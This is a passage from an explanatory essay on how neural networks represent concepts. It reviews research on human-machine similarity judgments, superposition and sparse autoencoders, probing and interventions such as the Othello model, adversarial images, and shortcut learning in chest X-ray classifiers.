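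The readable dimensions are weaker evidence than they look. Researchers fit them to the models' answers, so they describe the models' choices, and nobody has found 66 such dimensions inside ChatGPT. The method also favours readable results. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* explains that the method rules out negative numbers and pushes most of an object's numbers towards zero because people find a few positive properties easier to interpret. If a system's choices roughly follow everyday categories, the method will probably find dimensions with everyday names.

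In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) more directly compared people with VGG-16, an image-classifying network that neuroscientists often use. They used the vectors just before the network's final step to compute its choices for 20 million triplets. Describing these choices took 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people's. Across all the objects, the network's similarities correlated with people's at 0.55.

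Two members of the laboratory judged whether each dimension was mainly visual or had more to do with what the objects are and what they are for, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the dimensions from people were of the second kind, such as being related to food. Far more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as being round or green, or a mix of the two kinds. Four other networks had a similar visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

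One of the network's dimensions responded to something that animals often have in common with cages, although it seemed to be a dimension for animals because its highest-scoring pictures showed them. The usual methods for interpreting networks supported the names that people had given to its dimensions. Heat maps highlighted the relevant parts of each picture, and when the researchers generated pictures to score as high as possible on a dimension, the pictures fitted its name. Mahner and colleagues then looked for pictures on which the human and network animal dimensions differed. Pictures that scored high for people and low for the network still showed animals, while those that scored high only for the network showed cages, mesh and natural objects.

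The researchers then removed the dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network left out the same object because of different dimensions. For example, if the pictures show a green frog, a green lizard and a red brick, a person who groups objects by kind will leave out the brick, and so will a network that groups them by colour. If a white rabbit then replaces the lizard and a green cucumber replaces the brick, the person will leave out the cucumber and the network will leave out the rabbit.

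If a person judged similarity by kind of object and a network judged it by colour, a collection of only green animals and red bricks wouldn't reveal the difference, however many triplets were tested. The two would agree about every triplet with an odd one out, and representational similarity analysis would give a very high correlation. Researchers need pictures that separate the two cues, and to choose them they need some idea of what the network might be using.

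People may also recognise objects by visual cues, and use their knowledge of animals and food only when asked to compare things, as Mahner and colleagues accept. If so, the network would be a better model of how people see, but it would still lack something that people use to judge similarity. VGG-16 is also an old and fairly simple network, and the results from CLIP suggest that newer training methods reduce the visual bias without removing it.

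### Typical and untypical birds

People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. Most would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' vectors with the results of classic experiments in which people sorted words into categories and rated how typical each one was. The vectors formed broad groups much like people's, but distances within a group matched the typicality ratings poorly.

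Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in compression, which means storing information in less space by leaving out detail. A system that represents robins and penguins by a single point for birds saves space but loses the fact that penguins don't fly. The researchers measured how well each set of categories balanced the space it saved against the detail it lost. By this measure the models did better than people, whose categories seem to keep detail that takes a lot of space to store.

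That extra detail isn't necessarily a fault in human concepts. A person needs to know how a penguin will behave as well as which group it belongs to, and the measure doesn't count knowledge of behaviour. The finding only partly fits the results from Muttenthaler and colleagues. Language models got the broad groups roughly right but missed the detail, whereas vision models had the most trouble with broad distinctions. Perhaps this is because people often write that a penguin is a bird, while a photograph of a lizard doesn't come with a statement that it is an animal.

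### How context changes similarity

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's judgments of similarity depend on context and can even depend on the order of comparison. For example, people tend to find North Korea more like China than China like North Korea. This conflicts with our assumption so far that two objects have one fixed similarity. A distance can't represent this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. If Tversky is right, Churchland's idea that a concept's meaning is its position in a space needs at least some revision.

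A simple revision is to keep the positions but let the context change how much each dimension counts. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that this can fit human judgments very well. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to vision models. One of its examples uses pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The dog is the odd one out if you are thinking about vehicles, but if a picture of a deer makes you think about animals, the odd one out is the canoe.

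Suppose the first coordinate stands for animals and the second for vehicles, so that the dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (1, 1). The ordinary formula, xᵀy, multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, which gives the cart a similarity of 1 to both the dog and the canoe. Born and colleagues use xᵀAy instead, where A is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context picture. If the network responds to the deer by doubling the weight of the first coordinate and halving that of the second, the cart's similarity is 2 to the dog and 0.5 to the canoe, so the model leaves out the canoe.

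The test covered three vision models and their aligned versions. In each case, the model with context matched about 7 to 10 percentage points more of the human choices than one that had learned a single fixed formula. The best of them rose from about 60% to 69%. Alignment with people and sensitivity to context therefore seem to complement each other.

However, the odd-one-out choices were inferred from a different task. Participants saw the deer surrounded by eight other pictures and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned these answers into triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with one rejected picture. The rejected picture counts as the odd one out because it was less like the deer, so a model that is given the deer has an obvious advantage over one that isn't. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the two chosen pictures needn't be very similar to each other.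 The experiment shows that the new formula can use context, but it provides little evidence of how much a deer in the corner would change a person's comparison of a dog with a cart.

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), researchers used people's choices about triplets of words to place the words in a three-dimensional space. The space predicted 75% of new choices, as often as people agreed with each other. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) summarises the comparison with machines: people's conceptual structure stayed the same across cultures, while that of language models changed with the task. A person who lists the properties of a lizard and then compares it with a frog seems to rely on the same concept both times. It would be harder to say that a model had a single concept if it arranged animals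 one way for the first task and another way for the second.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports the opposite. When language models had to infer which concept a prompt was about, their representations approached a shared structure that didn't depend on the context, and this structure predicted people's judgments. The two studies were two years apart and used different tasks, so either better models or the choice of task could explain the different results.

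### The claim that models converge

If different models organise the world in much the same way, one might think they have discovered how it is organised. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue along these lines in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks improve, they converge on one statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. One reason they give is that a picture of a cat and a sentence about a cat both come from the same world. They add that fewer representations are suitable for many tasks than for one, so networks that do many tasks well should have similar representations.

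To test this hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each pair, they found the picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model's space and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's space, then measured what fraction of neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that two lists of ten neighbours would have fewer than two in common on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of this size reflects strong agreement with a lot of noise or just weak agreement.

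Later studies give some support to a more modest claim. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined over 200,000 dimensions in vision networks with different designs and training tasks. Some dimensions occurred in many of the networks, including some related to meaning as well as some related to simple visual patterns. The study of natural scenes described earlier found that vectors from language models fitted people's judgments about both pictures and captions. Networks that combined vision with language fitted the judgments about pictures even better, probably because captions leave out some of what people see.

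Other results count against the strong form of convergence. Before alignment, Muttenthaler and colleagues' vision models had dissimilar structures if they had learned from different tasks, and they came to resemble one another only after learning from the same teacher. *MAME*, a study that used people's responses to search for image changes they can't see, found that people and networks matched fairly well on high-level image features but not on low-level ones. The researchers suggest that the low-level mismatch is partly because the first layer of the network they tested has no filters for coarse patterns. So networks may share some dimensions while differing in many others, and how much they seem to converge will depend on which dimensions a study measures.

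Nearly all of these comparisons concern single objects or scenes, which leaves out much of what people think about. A measure of similarity could place "Jerry loves Paul" very close to "Paul loves Jerry" because they involve the same people and the same relation, even though they mean different things. Two systems that agreed about every object in THINGS might therefore still differ in how they represent who did what to whom.

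Two models might agree because they learned from the same human record, not only because they represent the same world. Their training text and photographs often overlap, and people decided what to photograph and how to describe it. This matters more for creditworthiness than for cats, since several banks' networks could agree partly because they all learned the same prejudice from human assessors.

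## Evidence from inside the models

A similarity score compares whole vectors, so it can't show whether a particular part of a network stands for cats. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network for a part that responds to cats, then test what the rest of the network does with it.

### From a cat unit to mixed units

In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network with about a billion connections on ten million unlabelled still pictures from YouTube videos. The network learned only to reconstruct the pictures from its own internal description of them. The researchers then searched for the neuron that best detected cat faces. It classified about 75% of the test pictures correctly. Always answering "no cat" would have scored about 65%, because most of the pictures showed something else. So the neuron had learned something about cats without any labels, but it was a weak detector.

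Later methods matched units to concepts automatically. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes one called network dissection. It marks the region of a picture where a unit is most active and compares this with outlines of named objects drawn by a separate program. Suppose the unit's region covers 100 pixels, the outline of an aeroplane covers 150, and they share 50. Together they cover 200 pixels, so the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25. The method names the unit after the concept whose outlines overlap most with the unit's regions across many pictures. In a network that had learned to label scenes, it found a unit for aeroplanes, although the labels were words like "airfield" and "hangar". Räz takes such results as evidence that networks learn some relations between concepts, such as the one between planes and hangars.

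These names are less reliable than they sound. The original 2017 version of the method accepted any overlap above 0.04. It also took names from a fixed list of concepts, so a unit that responded to something missing from the list could still get the name of something on it. A person who inspects the pictures isn't limited to the list, but may still misidentify what the unit responds to. In Räz's example, the network might detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane.

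Many units don't fit any single name. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction for AI researchers, quotes a description of one unit that responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs, and to the shiny fronts of cars. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that most units in a small language model were similarly mixed. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

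### Three features in two dimensions

One explanation for why a network mixes cats with cars is that it has to keep track of more features than it has units. On this account, each feature is a direction in the vector space, as the rotation example suggested it could be, and the network fits in extra features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a network has to represent cats, cars and Korean text in a layer with only two units. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for Korean text. A later layer can read a feature by multiplying the layer's vector by the feature's direction, just as a classifier scores a label. Multiplying any two of the directions together in the same way gives about −0.5, which measures how much they overlap.

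| What is present | Vector | Cat reading | Car reading | Korean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A cat and a car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the overlap causes no error when only a cat is present. With a cat and a car, the network still detects the right two features, but at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel out and it detects none of them. So superposition works well only for features that rarely occur together. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, so the network can represent far more features than it has units.

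The example also shows why single units are hard to interpret. The first unit has the value 1 for a cat and −0.5 for either of the others, so a researcher who recorded only this unit would find that it responded to all three. That wouldn't mean the network confuses cats with cars.

### Taking a vector apart

If features overlap like this, researchers need a way to recover them. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the vectors a model has already computed. It has a long list of candidate features, usually many more than there are numbers in the vector. For each candidate, it multiplies the vector by a set of weights, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives a list of strengths, most of them zero. The autoencoder then multiplies each candidate's direction by its strength and adds everything up to rebuild the original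 vector. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where x is the original vector, x̂ is the rebuilt one, the a's are the strengths, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises them.

The penalty matters because a vector can usually be rebuilt in several ways. The vector (2, 0) in the example above is exactly two units of cat, but it is also exactly three units of cat plus one of car and one of Korean text. The strengths add up to 2 in the first version and 5 in the second. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.5, so training favours the version with only cat.

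The autoencoder's features come without names, so researchers label each one, sometimes using a language model, by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million candidate features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

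The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading. The network dimension that seemed to represent animals, for example, also responded to cages. One thing may activate a feature strongly while a wider range of things activates it weakly, so a label that fits the top twenty examples also needs to be tested on weaker ones.

A bigger difficulty is that the features depend on the size of the autoencoder. San Francisco had one feature in the version with one million candidates, two in the version with four million, and eleven in the largest. We can't tell from these counts how many concepts of San Francisco the model has.

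The penalty helps to explain the splitting. Let (1, 0) be the direction for dogs and (0, 1) the direction for whatever is special about poodles, so that a text about a poodle has the vector (1, 1). Rebuilding that vector from these two directions takes strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A new candidate with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can do it alone with a strength of about 1.41. An autoencoder with room for another candidate can therefore reduce the penalty by adding one for poodles, and its "dog" feature then stays at zero when the text is about a poodle. Somebody who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent poodles as dogs, when the zero comes from the autoencoder. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this absorption in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also list features that never activate and features that change from one training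 run to the next.

Some features may take up several dimensions rather than a single direction. A direction can represent how much of something is present, but the days of the week don't differ in amount. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days in a circle, which takes two dimensions. By changing a day's position on the circle, they could change the model's answer about which day comes two days after Monday. An autoencoder that listed the days as seven separate features would miss their order, which is a large part of what people know about them.

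### Reading, using and predicting

A successful probe shows that a layer contains some information, which is weaker than showing that the network uses it. Suppose the bank trains a probe on SmartCredit's middle layer and finds that the probe can predict how many Twitter followers an applicant has. That number was in the input, so the middle layer may still contain it even if the later layers ignore it completely.

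A complicated probe is even weaker evidence, because it may compute the property itself. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it learns those too, its success with the real labels is little evidence that the model represents the property.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers can erase it and see whether the output gets worse. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this to the language model BERT in 2021, the properties that a probe could read most easily were not reliably the ones that most affected the model's predictions. Even when erasing a property makes the output worse, this shows only that the network used something in that part of the vector. The evidence is stronger if researchers replace the property with a different one and the behaviour changes as the concept predicts. If a direction in SmartCredit stands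 for late payments, adding late payments to Lucie's vector should lower her score, but by less if she has since repaid everything.

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2023 with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board, and a legal move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line. The trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of games. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. A probe classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's vectors, with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network.

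They then edited the vectors until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and continued running the model. Checked against the edited boards, its new predictions averaged about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.6 for its original predictions. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

This is strong evidence, because changing a disc affects which moves are legal elsewhere on the board, and only something that works like a board state would predict where. But black and white were not quite the right concepts, and the original probes for them had to be fairly complicated. Neel Nanda and colleagues found soon afterwards that simple directions worked almost perfectly if the probe looked for the current player's discs and the opponent's discs instead. This is a sensible way to represent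 the board because the model predicts the moves of both players in turn, though a person describing the board would probably still use the colours.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is better known but is weaker evidence. When Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and, when asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, and it does so on the right subject. But having a concept of the bridge doesn't make people believe they are the bridge. We can also learn little from such an extreme value about what the feature does in ordinary use. A test closer to the Othello one would replace the feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge and check whether the model's answers about the city, colour and year of opening all changed to match.

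### Possible, impossible and nonsensical

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that mark a more abstract distinction. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday "inconceivable", the researchers' term for something that makes no sense. People easily tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, although *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that they give both almost no chance of happening. A model that represented only how likely an event is would have trouble telling the two apart.

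To find a direction, Lepori and colleagues gave a model pairs of sentences that differed in one of these ways, such as the ones about snow and fire. For each pair, they took the vector at each sentence's full stop and subtracted one from the other. They averaged many such differences to get the direction. They then took sentence pairs from other collections and checked whether the two sentences' vectors in each pair lay in the expected order along it.

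They tried this on eleven models. In those with at least two billion parameters, the directions did as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better. The collections included some misleading sentences. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, but "microscope" suits the topic, so models tend to give it a higher probability than the same sentence with "traveler". With the directions, the sentence with "traveler" still scored higher. In smaller models the results were mixed.

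The directions also predicted how people would answer. Lepori and colleagues placed each event along three of them and used its position to estimate what share of people would call it possible. These are some of their examples for the model Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to … | People who said it was possible | Estimate from the directions | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
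| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

An estimate based on three directions has an advantage over one based on a single probability because it has more inputs. But three random directions did worse, and so did the three along which the model's vectors vary most.

This shows only that the distinction is readable, and the evidence that models use it is weaker. When Lepori and colleagues pushed Gemma-2-2B towards the impossible, it completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "video game" or "snake" instead of "spoon". The method worked less well on Llama, which still had someone hit a ball with a hammer or a bat when pushed towards the inconceivable. The researchers used 30 openings and two models, and measured success by how low a probability the unedited model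 gave the new words. They compared the results only with no push at all. A push in a random direction might also have produced unlikely words, so they are right to call these results preliminary.

### Who helped whom

These tests examine concepts in isolation, but having a concept also involves being able to recombine it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks learn something like his method of combining people with roles, without being designed to.

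Researchers begin by guessing which items and roles a network represents, then fit an equation that builds a vector out of them. They replace the network's own vectors with the ones from the equation. If the network still gives the right answers, the equation has captured the information needed for the task. For small networks that reversed lists of letters, the best guess was that each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. With that guess, the substitute vectors worked at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. Giving every letter the same role worked badly, because reversing a list depends on the order of its letters. It worked well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

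McCoy and colleagues next analysed seven language models, using the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list. Their equation captured most of what a second network could recover about the words and their order. Because a second network recovered this information, the result doesn't show that the language models used it. For a stronger test, they gave one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They replaced its vectors for each problem at every layer and let it produce the answer. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

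They could also edit one part of a representation. In the earlier example, (4, −2, 3, 1) represented Jerry loving Paul. Replacing Paul with Mary, whose vector is (2, 0), means subtracting Paul's contribution, (3, −3, 1, −1), and adding Mary's, (2, −2, 0, 0). Unpacking the result, (3, −1, 2, 2), gives Jerry as the one who loves and Mary as the one who is loved. McCoy and colleagues made 31 kinds of edit like this in GPT-OSS, and on average the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time. In one edit, they changed the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, and the answer went from −14 to −34. In another, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists".

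McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the model uses unrelated vectors for "economists" as a subject and "economists" as an object. They left certain combinations out when they fitted the equation, then tested it on those combinations. The equation did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. This would be hard to explain unless the two uses of a word had something in common. The result also answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because a trained network can evidently have reusable parts.

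This result has limits. The researchers chose the roles in advance, and the scheme that worked best for GPT-OSS was different for each task. A good fit shows that the equation contains everything the network needs, but the equation may have more structure than the network does. The sentences also followed a few fixed patterns. Most importantly, the missing combinations were new only to the equation. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often fail on combinations that are new to them. In one earlier experiment, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often went wrong when it was an object. They suggest that a network might build shared structure only for combinations it has already encountered. If so, it would fall short of Evans's generality constraint, which also covers new combinations.

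### What a model can put into words

People can usually report the concepts they can reason with. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to find the corresponding states in Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how much a small change to an internal vector would raise the chance of that word appearing, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this over a thousand passages to remove effects specific to one context, which gave them a direction for each word at each layer.

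In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the direction for that word was strongly active. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the soccer and rugby directions in the model's internal vector, it answered "Rugby". In another experiment, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The directions for "nine" and then "seven" became active in successive layers, though neither word appeared in what it wrote.

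They also measured how much of a concept's representation can influence a report. They recorded the vector that came just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split what was left into a part made from at most 16 word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping each part in turn, with changes of equal size, had very different effects:

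| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept's vector made from word directions | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

So most of the difference between two concepts' vectors has almost no effect on which word the model reports. A probe trained on the whole vector could rely entirely on that part of the difference, in which case its success would not be evidence of what the model can report. The high figures are less surprising, though, given that Gurnee and colleagues chose the word directions for their effect on output, and they accept that some link with reports follows from the method.

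The results are more interesting when the answer is a different word from the one swapped. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss an example in which researchers replaced the model's representation of Spanish with that of French while it processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. It seems to have at least two states that carry information about the language, one for answering questions and another for choosing the next word. The first is more like a concept, because the model draws several inferences from it, while the second is more like a listener's ability to tell "r" from "l".

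In the same collection, Nanda reports that he repeated the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the method to miss some concepts and flag others that aren't there. Each direction belongs to a single vocabulary entry, so a model that splits numbers into digits may have a state for twenty-two that the method can't find. States that have no word for them would be even harder to detect.

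### What an intervention leaves undecided

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the part of the network that represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. AI researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that identifying one also identifies the other. An intervention is good evidence about the vehicle. If editing a direction makes a network treat a dog as a cat, then that direction affects the classification. But the edit would have the same effect if the direction represented "cat or fox at dusk" instead of "cat", so it doesn't show which of these is the content.

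Under some theories of content, interventions do help show that a state represents something. Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition is that the state carries information, and their second is that carrying this information is its function. A probe can provide evidence for the first. An edit to the state that changes behaviour in the right way is evidence for the second, because training is very unlikely to have preserved a state for carrying information that the network never used. This evidence is indirect because the edit shows what the state does now, while its function depends on what it did during training.

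Lepori and colleagues' directions raise a similar difficulty. They might represent what is possible or what people say is possible, and the two agree about cleaning clouds. A better test would use an event that sounds impossible but has happened, such as surviving a fall of 5,000 metres without a parachute. If both the model and people classed this as impossible, that would be evidence that the directions represent what people say is possible. Even then, someone could reply that the directions represent what is possible and that the model is wrong about this event, as people are.

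Even a very successful edit to the Othello model does not settle what the model represents. A game played with red and blue hats on 64 hooks could have the same rules as Othello and the same notation for recording moves. A model trained on records of that game could have exactly the same weights. Editing a disc in one model and a hat in the other would change the same numbers and lead to the same predictions. Someone who thinks meaning lies only in relations can say that both models represent the same abstract structure, and that neither represents discs or hats. Someone who thinks meaning needs a link to the world will want to know which game the records came from.

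Every probe, autoencoder and edit would also give the same results for the two hospitals' identical arthritis networks. If Burge is right, only the doctors' use of the word "arthritis" could show which network was wrong about the thigh.

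## Errors and shortcuts that show what a classifier tracks

Once we have settled which outputs count as errors, we can use them to infer what a network responds to without looking inside it. A system that tracks cats should fail where cats are hard to see, such as at night or behind a curtain. If a system meant to detect cats fails where there is no grass, it has probably been tracking lawns.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs show cats, and that 475 of the cats are on grass. Of the other 500 photographs, 25 show grass. A network that labels a photograph "cat" whenever it detects grass gets 950 right. So does a network that detects the cats themselves but misses 50 that are badly lit or half hidden. Both score 95%, but on photographs of cats lying on carpets, the first gets none right and the second should still get about 90%.

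A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to name, such as grass in photos of cats. An ordinary test wouldn't distinguish a classifier that detects cats from one that detects grass, because engineers usually test on a set-aside part of their collection, where cats appear on grass as often as in the rest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives this as the reason networks that rely on shortcuts keep their high scores throughout development.

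### Cats with the skin of an elephant

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects by their shape or their texture. They made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, did so only 22% of the time. The figure rose to 81% for the same kind of network trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture a useless cue. So the preference for texture came largely from the original training pictures, in which texture was usually enough to identify the object.

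Newer models are closer to people in how often they classify by shape rather than texture. In 2023, Google's very large vision model ViT-22B chose the shape 87% of the time. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could raise the rate at which a model that takes both images and text chose shape from 49% to 72% by rewording the question alone. People can also attend to an animal's fur when asked, so this flexibility is perhaps more human than a fixed preference.

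The original test may also have exaggerated the problem. It forces a choice between two cues, so it can't show how well a network would do with either one alone. In a 2025 study, Tom Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and found that the older networks relied mostly on small pieces of shape, such as an ear or a paw, rather than on texture. Such networks could still make errors that people don't, for instance on a picture with all the right pieces in the wrong places.

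### Adversarial images

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network mislabel almost any picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. In a well-known example from the following year, a network classified a picture as a panda with 58% confidence and the altered picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Gradient descent normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, but an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to increase the error. A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. If a network simply multiplied each number by a weight of about 0.01 in size and added the results, changing every number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the score for "gibbon" would add 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 10.5, to that score. Softmax would then multiply the odds of "gibbon" against the other labels by e^10.5,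 or about 36,000. Real networks are more complicated, but many tiny changes can add up in much the same way.

A network fooled by an altered picture of a panda may still have learned something true about pandas. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations add patterns that really do predict the label, though people can't see them. To test this, they altered pictures until a network gave each one a new label chosen at random, then relabelled the pictures to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a second network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones. It got about 63% right across ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. It could only have learned this from the invisible patterns, so those patterns must also occur in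 ordinary pictures of cats.

This shows that some of the patterns are predictive, but not that all adversarial images work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes images that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some predictive patterns are linked to features people can see, while others are accidents of how somebody collected the pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the patterns are much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. If the patterns were as much a part of cats as whiskers are, we would expect most ways of learning about cats to benefit from them.

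The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that the patterns might be artefacts, which come about through the interaction of the world with the system that processes it. A lens flare is a familiar artefact. It isn't an object in the scene, but it isn't random either, and someone who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, calling the pattern a mistake or a real feature may be premature until we know how it arises. (Some useful cues may be ones that no person has a concept of.)

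People can sometimes guess how a machine will label a picture. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people pictures that look like static or abstract patterns but that networks confidently label as objects such as armadillos. Asked to choose between the machine's label and a random alternative, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. But Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers replied in 2020 that the agreement depended heavily on which alternatives were offered and which pictures the experimenters chose. Someone can pick "armadillo" over "bagel" because a picture has scaly stripes, without seeing an armadillo in it.

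Adversarial images are still a problem for vision models, though training on them helps. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on attacked versions of small pictures from ten categories. They estimated that people would reach only around 90% on such pictures, because some attacks alter what the picture seems to show.

### The hospital in the X-ray

A radiologist checking an X-ray for pneumonia examines the lungs. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a neural network also used information about which hospital the X-ray came from. They had about 158,000 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in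 Indiana.

A classifier's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Knowing only which hospital each X-ray came from is enough to get most of the way to the AUC of 0.931. Suppose we give every X-ray from Mount Sinai a score of 1 and every X-ray from the NIH a score of 0. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the cases without pneumonia came from the NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, the one with pneumonia gets the higher score with a probability of 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. In about another 25% of pairs,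 both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. Counting ties as half right brings the AUC to about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most small regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network could identify which of two departments at Mount Sinai had taken an X-ray. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

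That a network can recognise the hospital doesn't show that a pneumonia classifier uses it. So the researchers put together five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place, which differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. The overall rate was always 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
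| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

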